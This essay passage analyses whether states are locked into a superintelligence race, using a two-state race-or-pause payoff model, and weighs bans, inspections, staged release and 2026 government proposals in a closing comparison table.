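The usual objection is that each country would do better to keep racing whatever the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, test this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) with a model of two states that can each race or pause. Racing gives a state a better chance of building superintelligence first, but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A pause is a temporary halt for safety, so one state may still win the race later.

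A simplified version with two equally capable states shows how the incentives work. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time. Whenever a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and a catastrophe reduces both payoffs by *C*.

If its rival pauses, a state can expect 0.5 from pausing and 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) from racing, so pausing is better once *C* is above about 2. If its rival races, the state can expect 0.1 − 0.135*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 22.

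| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | Best choice for each state |
|---|---|
| Less than about 2 times | Race, whatever the other does |
| About 2 to 22 times | Pause if the other pauses, race if it races |
| More than about 22 times | Pause, whatever the other does |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They also describe a fourth, Subversion, in which a state with a clear lead pauses and a weaker one races to try to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain when losing is less terrible. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the two thresholds in the example fall to about 1.1 and 15. Treaties and inspections could make a real difference in the Trust situation, because both states want to pause and each only needs to know that the other will.

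In the same example, if everyone knew that alignment worked, the 15 percent risk would vanish and both states would do best to race. A ban is therefore hardest to justify to governments in the case where people most fear that obedient superintelligence will bring domination. Governments might still want a ban because they feared widespread misuse rather than losing control, but two governments that trusted their own systems could instead share superintelligence with each other and deny it to everyone else.

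Nobody is certain that alignment works, and states act on the risk they perceive. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans thought developers should wait until superintelligence is shown to be safe and controllable. That suggests a ban could be popular, though governments can easily continue a race that most voters dislike.

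### Does a ban need a ruler of its own?

Critics of a ban argue that whoever enforced it would become the dominant power that people were trying to avoid. But inspecting chips and data centres requires much less power than a superintelligence would give its holder. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a staff of a few thousand and no army. A corrupt inspector could steal secrets or overlook a hidden laboratory, but couldn't conquer anyone. Aguirre adds that only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory.

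Besides inspectors, a ban needs someone to punish violators by cutting off their chips, imposing sanctions or, as a last resort, bombing their data centres, as the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The strongest states would do most of this and would probably exempt themselves and their friends. That would be unfair, but it would mostly rely on power those states already have. A ruler with superintelligence could go much further because nobody could resist.

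The reply gets weaker over time. Suppose a superintelligence project needs 100,000 advanced chips today, and better methods cut that number to a third every year. After five years it would need about 400, which could fit in one large room. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses, which is Toner's objection to permanent nonproliferation. Limits on computing would slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need computers to test them, but probably wouldn't stop it.

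### "Never" and "not until"

A permanent ban would therefore need increasingly intrusive inspections, and might end in the kind of mass surveillance that Bostrom discusses. It would also give up whatever superintelligence could do to improve medicine or reduce poverty. Few serious proposals call for a permanent ban. Aguirre, for example, leaves open the possibility of building more powerful systems once humanity has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

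A ban that lasts until defences exist would, like staged release, give society time to prepare. Under staged release, the developer has the superintelligence while everyone else waits, and can use it to design better vaccines and repair software. Under a ban, nobody has it, so defenders would have only weaker AI, but no company could use the waiting period to take over. Work on the slowest defences, such as air filters, could continue.

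The hard part is deciding when to lift the ban. "When defences are ready" is too vague, since countries that benefit from waiting could always ask for more. A treaty could set measurable conditions, such as air filters in 90 percent of crowded indoor spaces, or operators repairing serious software flaws within a week. These conditions might still be wrong, because nobody knows what a superintelligent attacker would invent. If every project restarted on the same day, the leader's head start might be small, which would help a balance of power form. But states could spend the ban collecting chips and then race faster than before.

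### What governments are considering

The main proposals at the end of 2026 would slow or supervise development, and none would prohibit superintelligence or require anyone to share it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

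This staging applies inside the company as well as at release, so it could slow a leader that never publishes its best model. The wait is short for defenders, though, since Anthropic and OpenAI may need nearly seven months just to replace the weakened cryptography in their own systems. A company acting alone achieves even less. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, which is a reason to have independent officials write them.

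Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how the regulator used its powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to legally required staged release, because it would require approval before an advanced model's release.

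The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do more about models that companies keep for themselves. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits could be a step towards a conditional ban, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If costs fall at Epoch AI's rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $21 by then. All three proposals would also give the American government more control over American AI. That may reassure citizens who trust the government, but it may reassure other countries less.

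Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Those checks could be a first step towards the inspections that a ban or a treaty between rivals would need. As proposed, though, the compact is a set of principles that no one would enforce, and a government could meet the one on human oversight while denying superintelligence to every other country.

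The table compares the plans on the assumption that alignment works.

| Plan | Would it stop catastrophic attacks? | Would it stop domination? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate broad diffusion | Only if strong defences are already in place | Yes, if holders have comparable power and no leader strikes first | Nobody, except the holders themselves |
| Staged release | Yes, if defences are ready before each buffer ends | Poorly while the developer alone has the system, better afterwards | Developers now, regulators if the laws pass |
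| A few rival states | Fairly well at first, less well as costs fall | It protects the holders from each other, but hardly anyone else | The holders, through sabotage and control of chips |
| Joint American and Chinese control | Fairly well while the two cooperate | No, the two governments would dominate everyone else | The two governments |
| A ban until defences exist | It stops attacks that need superintelligence, unless someone cheats | Yes, unless a secret project succeeds | Inspectors, with powerful states behind them |
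| A permanent ban | The same at first, but cheating gets easier every year | Yes at first, though enforcement could become oppressive | Inspectors with ever wider powers |
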